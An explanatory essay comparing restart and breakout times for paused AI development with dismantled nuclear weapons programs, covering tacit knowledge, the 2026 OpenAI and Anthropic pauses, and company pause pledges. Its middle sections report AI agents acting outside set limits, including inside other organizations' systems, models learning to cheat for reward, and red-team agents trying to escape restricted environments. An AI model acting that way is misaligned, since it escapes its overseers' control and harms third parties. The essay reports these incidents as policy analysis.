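# How quickly restraint can be reversed: paused AI development compared with dismantled weapons programs

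## What restart time and breakout time measure

Restraint is a decision by a state or company not to build something it could build, or to stop building it. In the older cases, which concern weapons, governments have dismantled nuclear arsenals, closed chemical weapons plants, shut down reactors and suspended nuclear tests. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given date) have pledged to pause under certain conditions and have sometimes paused, and researchers have drafted treaties that would require all developers to stop.

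Some kinds of restraint can be reversed much faster than others. A state that has melted down its bomb cores and scrapped the workshops that made them has to make both again, which may take years. A company that stops training a model normally keeps its staff, its compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models) and the model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), which it can copy, store or delete. It can resume training within weeks. Does such easy reversal make restraint less costly to try, and does it also give rivals less reason to believe in it?

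### Restart, breakout and response

Restart time is the time from a decision to resume halted work until that work is running again. Breakout time is the time from a decision to abandon restraint until the developer has the capability that others fear. The two are easy to confuse, but for AI they can differ greatly.

Suppose a company halts a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a late stage of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback, because it worries that the finished model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company changes its mind on a Monday, and its engineers have the run going again by Thursday, so the restart time is three days. If the model needs about six more months of training to gain that ability, the breakout time is about six months, and rivals who hear of the restart on Thursday have not yet lost anything.

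The response window is the time rivals have to detect a breakout and answer it before it succeeds. It cannot be longer than the breakout time, and it is shorter if the early steps are not visible. If the breakout time is six months but the first month of the resumed run looks from outside like ordinary data center activity, the window is five months. Rivals who need two months to notice and two more to act will then finish with a month to spare. If better training methods cut the breakout time to four months, the window shrinks to three and the same rivals are a month late, although the restart time is still three days.

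In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of two rivals under an AI pause, the value of even a timely alarm depends on whether the response wins back the advantage in dispute. In the model, the leader's time to react also shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap between the two sides stays the same. While both comply, their capabilities stand still but their stock of compute keeps growing, so the side that is behind could close the gap faster if it cheated.

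Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" more narrowly. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet by a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN's nuclear inspectorate), gives the usual definition: the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that this covers only producing the uranium, in gas form, and that the country would still have to design and build the explosive device. Estimates of how long that would take vary, and the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* mentions a view that Iran would need two years to assemble a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, supporters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal praised its 12-month breakout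 time as a buffer. Iran would need more time after those 12 months to make a usable weapon.

AI has no agreed end point, even of this partial kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to halt AI development, argues for stopping early partly because the field lacks reliable methods to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Any single figure for AI breakout time is therefore a guess about the end point as well as the speed.

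### Freeze, disablement, dismantlement

A party can halt a program to different degrees. In a freeze, it stops running the plant but leaves it intact. In disablement, it makes the plant slow to restart, for instance by removing components that are hard to replace. In dismantlement, it takes apart the plant or the weapons.

An AI developer carries out a freeze when it halts a training run and saves the half-trained model. Disablement might resemble restricting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' queries but become very inefficient for a large training run. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes this as one option for policing a treaty, but presents it as early-stage research, and it might fail if developers get better at training across scattered sites. Dismantlement would mean destroying the chips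 or deleting every copy of the weights.

Restart time depends on what a party has kept as well as on the depth of its restraint. A company that deletes its weights but keeps its chips, code and staff can train the model again, this time knowing that the approach works.

### The parts of a program

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse requires unraveling the whole network. For judging restart times, it helps to use five parts instead: material, equipment, designs, skilled people and permission. The first two split Ritchie's "materials" into what goes into the product and the machinery that makes it. Designs and skilled people split "competencies" into what is written down and what people know. Permission combines meanings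 and institutions, which together determine whether anyone may go ahead.

The nuclear column below draws on the list of prerequisites in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The list includes enriched uranium, processing plants, money and a test site.

| Part | Nuclear weapons program | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
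| Material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU: at least 20% of the isotope U-235; weapons usually use about 90%) | Training data and existing model weights |
| Equipment | Reactors, enrichment and processing plants, workshops for metal and explosives, a test site | Compute: chips, data centers, electricity |
| Designs | Drawings, specifications, simulation programs, records of past tests | Algorithms, training code, records of past runs |
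| Skilled people | Physicists, chemists, machinists, specialists in materials and electronics | Researchers and engineers who have managed large training runs |
| Permission | A government's order and budget, treaty obligations, public consent | A decision by executives or the board, company safety rules, any law or treaty |

The comparison is inexact in places. Weights are an AI developer's closest equivalent to bomb material, since both are the expensive output of the equipment. But weights can be copied and plutonium can't, so a developer with one surviving copy can restore its whole stock at once.

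If a party rebuilds its missing parts in parallel, the slowest of them sets the restart time:

restart time = max(material, equipment, designs, people, permission)

where each term is the time needed to replace that part, and zero if the party still has it. Imagine a state that needs four years to make its HEU again, two to rebuild its workshops and one to hire staff. Its restart time is four years. Hiring twice as fast would gain it nothing, and an inspector who made hiring twice as slow would gain nothing either. The rule fails where one part has to wait for another. A state that has also scrapped its enrichment plant must rebuild the plant before it can enrich any uranium, and those two times add up.

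For a developer that has paused a training run and kept everything, four of the five terms are zero. The remaining term is permission, so the restart time is roughly the time the people in charge take to approve it, plus a few days of engineering.

Algorithms, one of the five parts, can also improve while the work is stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level to a third each year. It concludes that a limit on compute alone would let progress continue through algorithms. If research continued during a two-year halt in training and the trend held, the same model would need about a ninth of the computation by the end. The restart time would be the same, but the breakout time could be much shorter.

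### Skill that documents do not record

Skilled people are the hardest part for outsiders to count. An inspector can weigh uranium and photograph a building, but much of what a good engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully record. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, since nobody learns it from a manual. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file has the knowledge.

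In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi used this distinction to challenge the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a state that wanted them back would have to go through something like the original invention again. MacKenzie sets out their three kinds of evidence at length in his book *Knowing Machines*, which includes the study as a chapter.

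The physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, started with most of the theory and expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that once there was enough plutonium, putting a bomb together would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and getting detonators to fire at almost the same instant.

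MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers by then had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still described their work as a matter of judgment. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

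Countries that tried to copy the bomb still needed years of work. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Stalin gave the project top priority. It took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and needed five. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still spent several years learning to make it work. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but had no weapon by 1991, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor and partly because it was short of skilled staff.

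The most serious objection is that a state in a hurry does not need a good bomb. All the well-documented programs aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, and most of the designers interviewed had spent their careers on weapons built to very fine tolerances. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone with the fissile material could make a crude weapon from readily available parts. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they cannot rule out the crude route. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they say that South Africa's program took it to some extent.

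A second difficulty, which bears more directly on restart times, is that every national program on record had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon. We therefore cannot tell how much of those four or five years was spent relearning skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and decline to estimate how long weapon design takes. Their evidence supports the claim that a program requires more than a set of drawings, but it does not provide a figure for the "people" term above.

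The uninvention argument also concerns a very long gap, something like two generations, long enough for everyone with practical experience to have died or retired. Five years after a state dismantles its weapons, most of the designers are still alive and the state can try to rehire them. A developer that pauses for a month need not lose anyone. If AI researchers left during a longer halt, many would presumably join competitors and stay in practice, so their skills would not be lost as uninvention requires.

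Where skills really have faded, both the restart time and the response window are longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows a return to weapons. In a world with good intelligence agencies, they suggest, the delay might let others detect the effort before it succeeded.

### What a rival needs to find out

When a party claims to have stopped work, a rival wants to know whether it really has, how soon it could resume, and whether it intends to. Each question requires different evidence, though people often argue about them as if they were one.

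Inspectors and intelligence agencies have to establish whether work has stopped. Nuclear programs need conspicuous plants, and according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed even South Africa's small covert program in reasonable detail. Large AI data centers are conspicuous too. Scher notes that one widely used AI chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Outsiders can locate the chips much more easily than they can establish what the chips are doing, and a ban on research is even harder to check. In August 2025 Scher, who favors such a ban, called this a weak point of his own plan.

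How soon work could resume depends on which of the five parts the party has kept. An outsider can estimate this time without knowing the party's motives, and the estimate stays useful as long as the parts stay where they are. Of the three questions, a breakout estimate addresses only how soon work could resume.

An inventory of what a country or developer has does not show what it intends to do. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* reports disagreement over whether Tehran had even made the relevant policy decisions, although outsiders had studied its capacity closely for years. Intentions can also change faster than plants, as when a government falls or a board replaces a chief executive. Rivals may look for a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate. A freeze by itself is a poor one, because a developer can leave its chips installed,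 its weights in storage and its staff on the payroll whether it means to stay stopped or is waiting for a better moment.

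## How quickly OpenAI and Anthropic resumed after their 2026 pauses

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier AI, each stopped parts of their work for days or weeks. The pauses between July and September were triggered by a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) acted outside the limits the companies had set, in some cases inside other organizations' systems. As far as anyone outside can tell, both companies kept their chips, model weights and staff throughout, so all of these pauses were freezes.

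| Developer | Work halted | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | After the July incident (OpenAI gave no date) | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold by August 18 | August 28 |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From September 20 | October 1 |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Before August 31 | RL environments after several weeks |
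| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Planned start in November | January at the earliest |

### OpenAI's summer pause

Right after the July incident, OpenAI began by halting internal inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, engineers restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume.

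OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the time to harden its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a September 1 post about a model then awaiting release, places the two weeks after the July incident but gives no dates. Shepparton News reported that the company did not reply when asked when the slowdown had begun. The two-week pause was already over when OpenAI described it publicly on August 18.

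The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations before going ahead, and it restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The hold lasted at least ten days and less than two months. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. It is therefore unclear whether engineers resumed a half-finished run on August 28 or launched it for the first time.

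Axios reported on August 18, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet the tougher standard. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including work on customer-facing products, smaller-scale training and other research, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources toward safety, so at least some of the capacity freed by the pause could be used there.

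The cost is harder to establish than the dates. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts who spoke to Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes whatever the company lost by training its models later.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring continued to use compute after the pause. OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20% as much as the inference it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. If a run used all its compute on monitored inference and the company added no chips, the run would proceed at 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its former speed, and 30 days of training would take 36. The real slowdown should be smaller, because a reinforcement learning run also uses compute to update the model.

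### The 11-day halt in September

The next, broader halt began on September 20, when OpenAI stopped a training run after an incident involving the agent in it. The company then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

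Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and do more red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find weak points. Teams of AI agents did part of the red-teaming by trying to break out of restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI made the repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune quotes the company's statement that RL training and internal inference of its frontier models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

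Some news sites gave a different date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on September 2, which would make the pause 29 days long. That date appears to be missing a zero, since 11 days before October 1 is September 20, the date IANS took from OpenAI's report on the incident.

Most of the work stopped for slightly less than 11 days, because OpenAI ordered the general halt some time after it had stopped the single run. It never restarted that run, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

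OpenAI's statement refers to "internal inference", which suggests customers could keep using its products. The company also held its developer conference in San Francisco on September 29, two days before training resumed. Reports of the restart give no figure for the cost of the halt.

### Three weeks without an announcement

OpenAI announced its October 1 restart on October 23, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause. When OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on August 28, it told the public within four days.

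It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI knew sooner. The company had given private notice before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay that model. It may have done the same in October, but neither the Reuters report nor the passages The Tribune quotes contain any sign of it. On October 22 two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, but they had carried out the review earlier in the year, so it is not evidence that they knew training had resumed.

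A rival who relied on public statements would have believed for those 22 days that training was still halted. The delay matters more when the breakout time is short. If the resumed work had needed six months to produce a capability that others feared, the rival would have lost about an eighth of its time to respond. If the work had needed only six weeks, the rival would have lost more than half.

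### Anthropic's pauses in August and November

Anthropic's first pause was more selective. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks with a way to score them. A developer can switch off the riskier environments and keep training in the others. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

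Fortune (2026) reported that both companies saw reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble, since a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating or doing something harmful. Both built monitoring tools in response. Under OpenAI's procedure, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some alerts will turn out to be false after that deadline, so a company that works this way has to be able to stop a run at short notice and restart it easily.

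Anthropic's later pause was not prompted by an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30 by the company's chief executive, set out a delay to the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI, says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

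Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical employees to security, safety and alignment projects. It was also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models.

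Products already on sale were unaffected, and Anthropic kept adding to them. Tech Trenches notes in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, that updated versions of two of Anthropic's leading models came out on November 9. Investors did not seem troubled, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. But an index provider added the stock to its global indexes the same day, which obliges index funds to buy it, and Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

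The same post points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before November 30. On October 26, it wrote of delaying pretraining "for more than a month" in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. The post argues that outsiders never saw the original November start date and cannot observe the new one in January, so they depend on Anthropic for both. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even this critic believes the company did move something.

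The November delay is of little use for measuring restart times because the training run had not begun. The length of the delay reflects how long Anthropic was prepared to wait, and engineers could presumably have launched the run well before January if the company had told them to.

### Why the restart itself takes so little time

A pause consists of two stretches of time:

length of pause = time until the decision to resume + restart time

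OpenAI and Anthropic spent the first part of their 2026 pauses on repairs and tests, which largely determined how long each pause lasted. The length of a pause is therefore only an upper bound on the restart time. The tightest bound is 11 days, from OpenAI's September halt, and the restart itself probably took far less time because those 11 days also included red-teaming and fixes. This bound applies only to the work that resumed on October 1, not to the run OpenAI abandoned or to any smaller workloads that may have waited longer, as some did in August.

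A company that feared a rival was overtaking it could also drop its own conditions for resuming and skip the repairs. Resuming would then take only as long as the restart itself.

Engineers can restart a training run quickly because they have to do it often. A large run uses thousands of chips, some of which fail, so the software regularly saves the current weights and the other numbers it needs to continue from the same point. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 chips, in which the run stopped 466 times, or between eight and nine times a day. Even so, more than 90% of the time went into useful training.

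Resuming a training run after a deliberate two-week pause can involve more work than restarting it after a crash. Other teams may be using the chips, which then have to be reassigned, and the software may have changed. In August the slow step at OpenAI was moving workloads into more secure environments, which can take weeks if there are many workloads. But chips that have been serving customers or running smaller experiments are already powered, cooled and connected, and the people who know the run are still at the company, perhaps on a different project. The companies lacked only permission to resume, which their own executives could grant.

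These were about the easiest conditions possible for a quick restart. OpenAI and Anthropic were repairing their own systems and said from the start, or soon after, that they meant to continue. Neither had paused to reassure a competitor or a foreign government. A pause for that purpose might last for years, during which staff would leave and a company would find it hard to justify paying for chips it could not use as it wished. Ending it might also require more than one party's permission. The 2026 pauses provide no evidence about how long a restart would take after a pause of that kind.

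### Restart times if a developer gave up more

The table gives rough estimates of how long a developer would take to bring its work back to where it stopped if it had given up one of the parts that OpenAI and Anthropic kept. The estimates are for a large developer that still has its code and money.

| Part given up | Steps needed | Rough restart time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve the restart, free the chips, load the saved state | Hours to days |
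| Saved state of one RL run | Repeat the run from the pretrained model | Weeks to about three months |
| All model weights | Repeat pretraining and every later stage | About half a year |
| Chips, if others have some to rent | Sign contracts, move data and code | Weeks to months |
| Chips, if nobody has any to rent | Build, power and equip a data center | Four months at the very fastest, more often one to three years |
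| Most technical staff | Recruit experienced people, who then learn the code | Three months to a year |

The estimate for weights starts from Llama 3.1, whose largest model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, according to Meta's model card (2024). That is 78 days on 16,384 chips running without a break. Developers have since bought far more chips but have also trained larger models, so about three months remains a plausible length for pretraining. RL and the other late stages could add another two or three months.

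The delay would shrink if the developer waited before retraining. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate given in section 1, a developer that deleted its weights and changed its mind a year later could repeat three months of pretraining in one month on the same chips. Deleting weights therefore loses much of its effect as a restraint over time, unless the research stops too.

Giving up chips affects restart time the most, but the delay varies widely. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, its Memphis data center, in 122 days, though it used an existing factory building and moved unusually fast. A developer that starts with an empty field needs permits, power and cooling as well as chips, and might wait one to three years. But a developer that gave up its own chips while cloud companies still had spare ones could rent those instead. Its restart time would then depend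 on how much compute the rest of the industry was willing to sell, and the delay might be only a few weeks.

A developer that lost both its weights and its chips would have to build a data center before it could retrain. If building took two years and training took half a year, recovery would take two and a half years.

The figure for staff is the least certain. No frontier developer has lost most of its researchers and then tried to resume the same work, so the closest comparison is a company that began with nothing. xAI announced its founding in July 2023 and released Grok 3, which was competitive with the best models then available, in February 2025. In those 19 months it hired a team, built Colossus and trained several generations of models. It also had to catch up with rivals who kept improving, while a developer resuming its old work would only have to return to its own earlier level.

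xAI could recruit people who had been training large models at other companies only weeks before. A returning developer could do the same only if its competitors had kept training such models. If all of them had stopped ten years earlier, the developer would face the problem that MacKenzie and Spinardi described for bomb designers.

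## Company pledges to pause and the clauses that release them

In the pauses of 2026, each developer's executives decided when to stop and when to resume. With a written pledge, a company tries to make part of that decision in advance by committing to stop training if a test gives a certain result, whatever its executives would prefer at the time. How firmly the pledge binds them depends on who can rewrite it and what exceptions it contains.

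### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to the harm they could do and set out safeguards for the levels it had defined. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards. The company counted better algorithms as well as more compute as scaling, so the pledge covered more than large training runs. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

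Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation. Anthropic set the warning threshold below the level it considered dangerous, aiming for a sixfold margin. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It would resume once it had put the safeguards in place or shown that the threshold was overcautious. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, executives would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

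Under this version, competitors' conduct gave Anthropic almost no excuse to loosen its rules. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments.

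By May 2025 Anthropic had added a new, broader exception to its safety commitments. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still promised to pause training when it lacked the required security. It also promised to delete a model's weights if no stopgap would protect them, which would have been a much deeper restraint than a pause, though it expected to need this rarely. But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that total risk publicly and press the US government to act.

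### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay models in two cases, but only if they are "highly capable", which it defines roughly as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it must delay until it can match them.

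Suppose a competitor is three months behind Anthropic and has weak safeguards. Anthropic can't claim that nobody else will soon have a comparable model or that its competitors are safe, so neither duty applies. The 2023 policy would have required it to stop if its own safeguards were not ready, but the 2026 policy lets it choose whether to stop. Executives would also find stopping hardest in a close race with a careless rival.

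Anthropic later added a clarification, in April, stressing that it could still stop voluntarily, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, the company promises to "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. It did pause some work later that year, but it could have kept this promise without pausing.

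In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The American political climate had also turned against regulation. One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

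Anthropic credited the old policy with some success because its requirements had pushed staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company began using in May 2025. A pledge can therefore change what a company does without causing a pause, if its engineers finish the safeguards to avoid one.

### Two readings of the dropped pledge

Critics say the pledge bound Anthropic very little because the company could rewrite it. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, but it did not need the trust's consent. The policy was voluntary, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic handles its duties under laws such as California's in separate documents. Breaking or rewriting the pledge could make people trust the company less, and perhaps lead some staff who had joined because of the pledge to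 leave.

Anthropic had also adjusted its rules before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version of its rules extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it brought its stronger safeguards into service, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, judging that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks in question. Those reasons may be sound, but the company was judging its own compliance and could change a standard it found unsuitable.

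Anthropic can also change its policy without advance notice. In 2023 and 2025, it promised to publish changes before they took effect. Since version 3.0 of the policy, it has promised only to publish them on or before the effective date. Version 3.0 itself took effect the day it was announced, so a rival or government that had relied on the old pledge had no notice period in which to prepare.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the mast. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the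 policy that way and said the company should be held to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter essay, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such promises by AI companies.

Karnofsky's defense fits the 2025 text better than the 2023 one. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to make changes, but it told readers to expect mostly incremental ones and described substantial loosening as a response to an extreme emergency. Someone who read that policy when it came out had good reason to think ordinary commercial competition would not release the company from its pledge.

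The other reading is that the pledge was never sensible to keep. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The pledge also had no time limit. Anthropic would have had to stay paused until its safeguards were adequate, and it now doubted that one company could ever build some of them. An 11-day halt like OpenAI's in September 2026 requires a company to give up far less.

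This argument depends on the competitors really being less careful, and on Anthropic doing more good by staying at the front than its own models do harm. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. Any developer can also make the same argument. A company that considers itself the responsible one has a reason to continue for as long as anyone else does, and several companies can see themselves that way at once. The argument can justify dropping an unconditional pledge, but it gives rivals no reason to trust the conditional pledge that replaced it.

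### How other companies allow for competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to judge severe risks, has a similar exception. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase. OpenAI must also confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

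Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework, so the wording may have changed.

The companies differ in what happens when they don't know enough about their competitors:

| Framework | What competitors do | What follows | If the evidence is unclear |
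|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | One passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | The requirements stay |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | None is close, or all who are close can show strong safety | Anthropic must delay until it meets the standard | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | The requirements stay |
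| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either | Not specified |

The change at Anthropic is larger than it looks, because version 3.0 reversed the burden of proof. The company now needs evidence about its competitors before it has to delay, whereas in 2025 it needed evidence about a competitor before it could relax. AI developers know little about each other's unreleased models and safeguards, so they will often lack the evidence needed to depart from the default. If two companies each promised to delay only on strong evidence that the other was safe, both could continue without breaking their promises, even if both would have preferred to stop.

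A company can also release itself from a pledge by reading its own rules narrowly. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) notes that the models in the Hugging Face incident that July reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower standard.

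In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios reported that it did so after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Both companies thus reopened their rules as their models neared the higher danger levels, where compliance becomes burdensome. But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also tightened its standards by making its expanded monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

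### The offers of September 2026

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

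Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. If they could see training runs and were free to report what they saw, a competitor would not have to wait three weeks for a company to announce that it had resumed work. But they could not stop a run unless the company gave them that power. Neither company can enforce the other chief executive's promise. Either could end the arrangement, though doing so would cause it some embarrassment, and if Anthropic withdrew, OpenAI would have no commitment left to match.

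The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is an even weaker commitment, because employees cannot order their company to stop a training run. If the company ignored them, they could object publicly or resign. The company might take those responses seriously if enough of its best researchers had signed.

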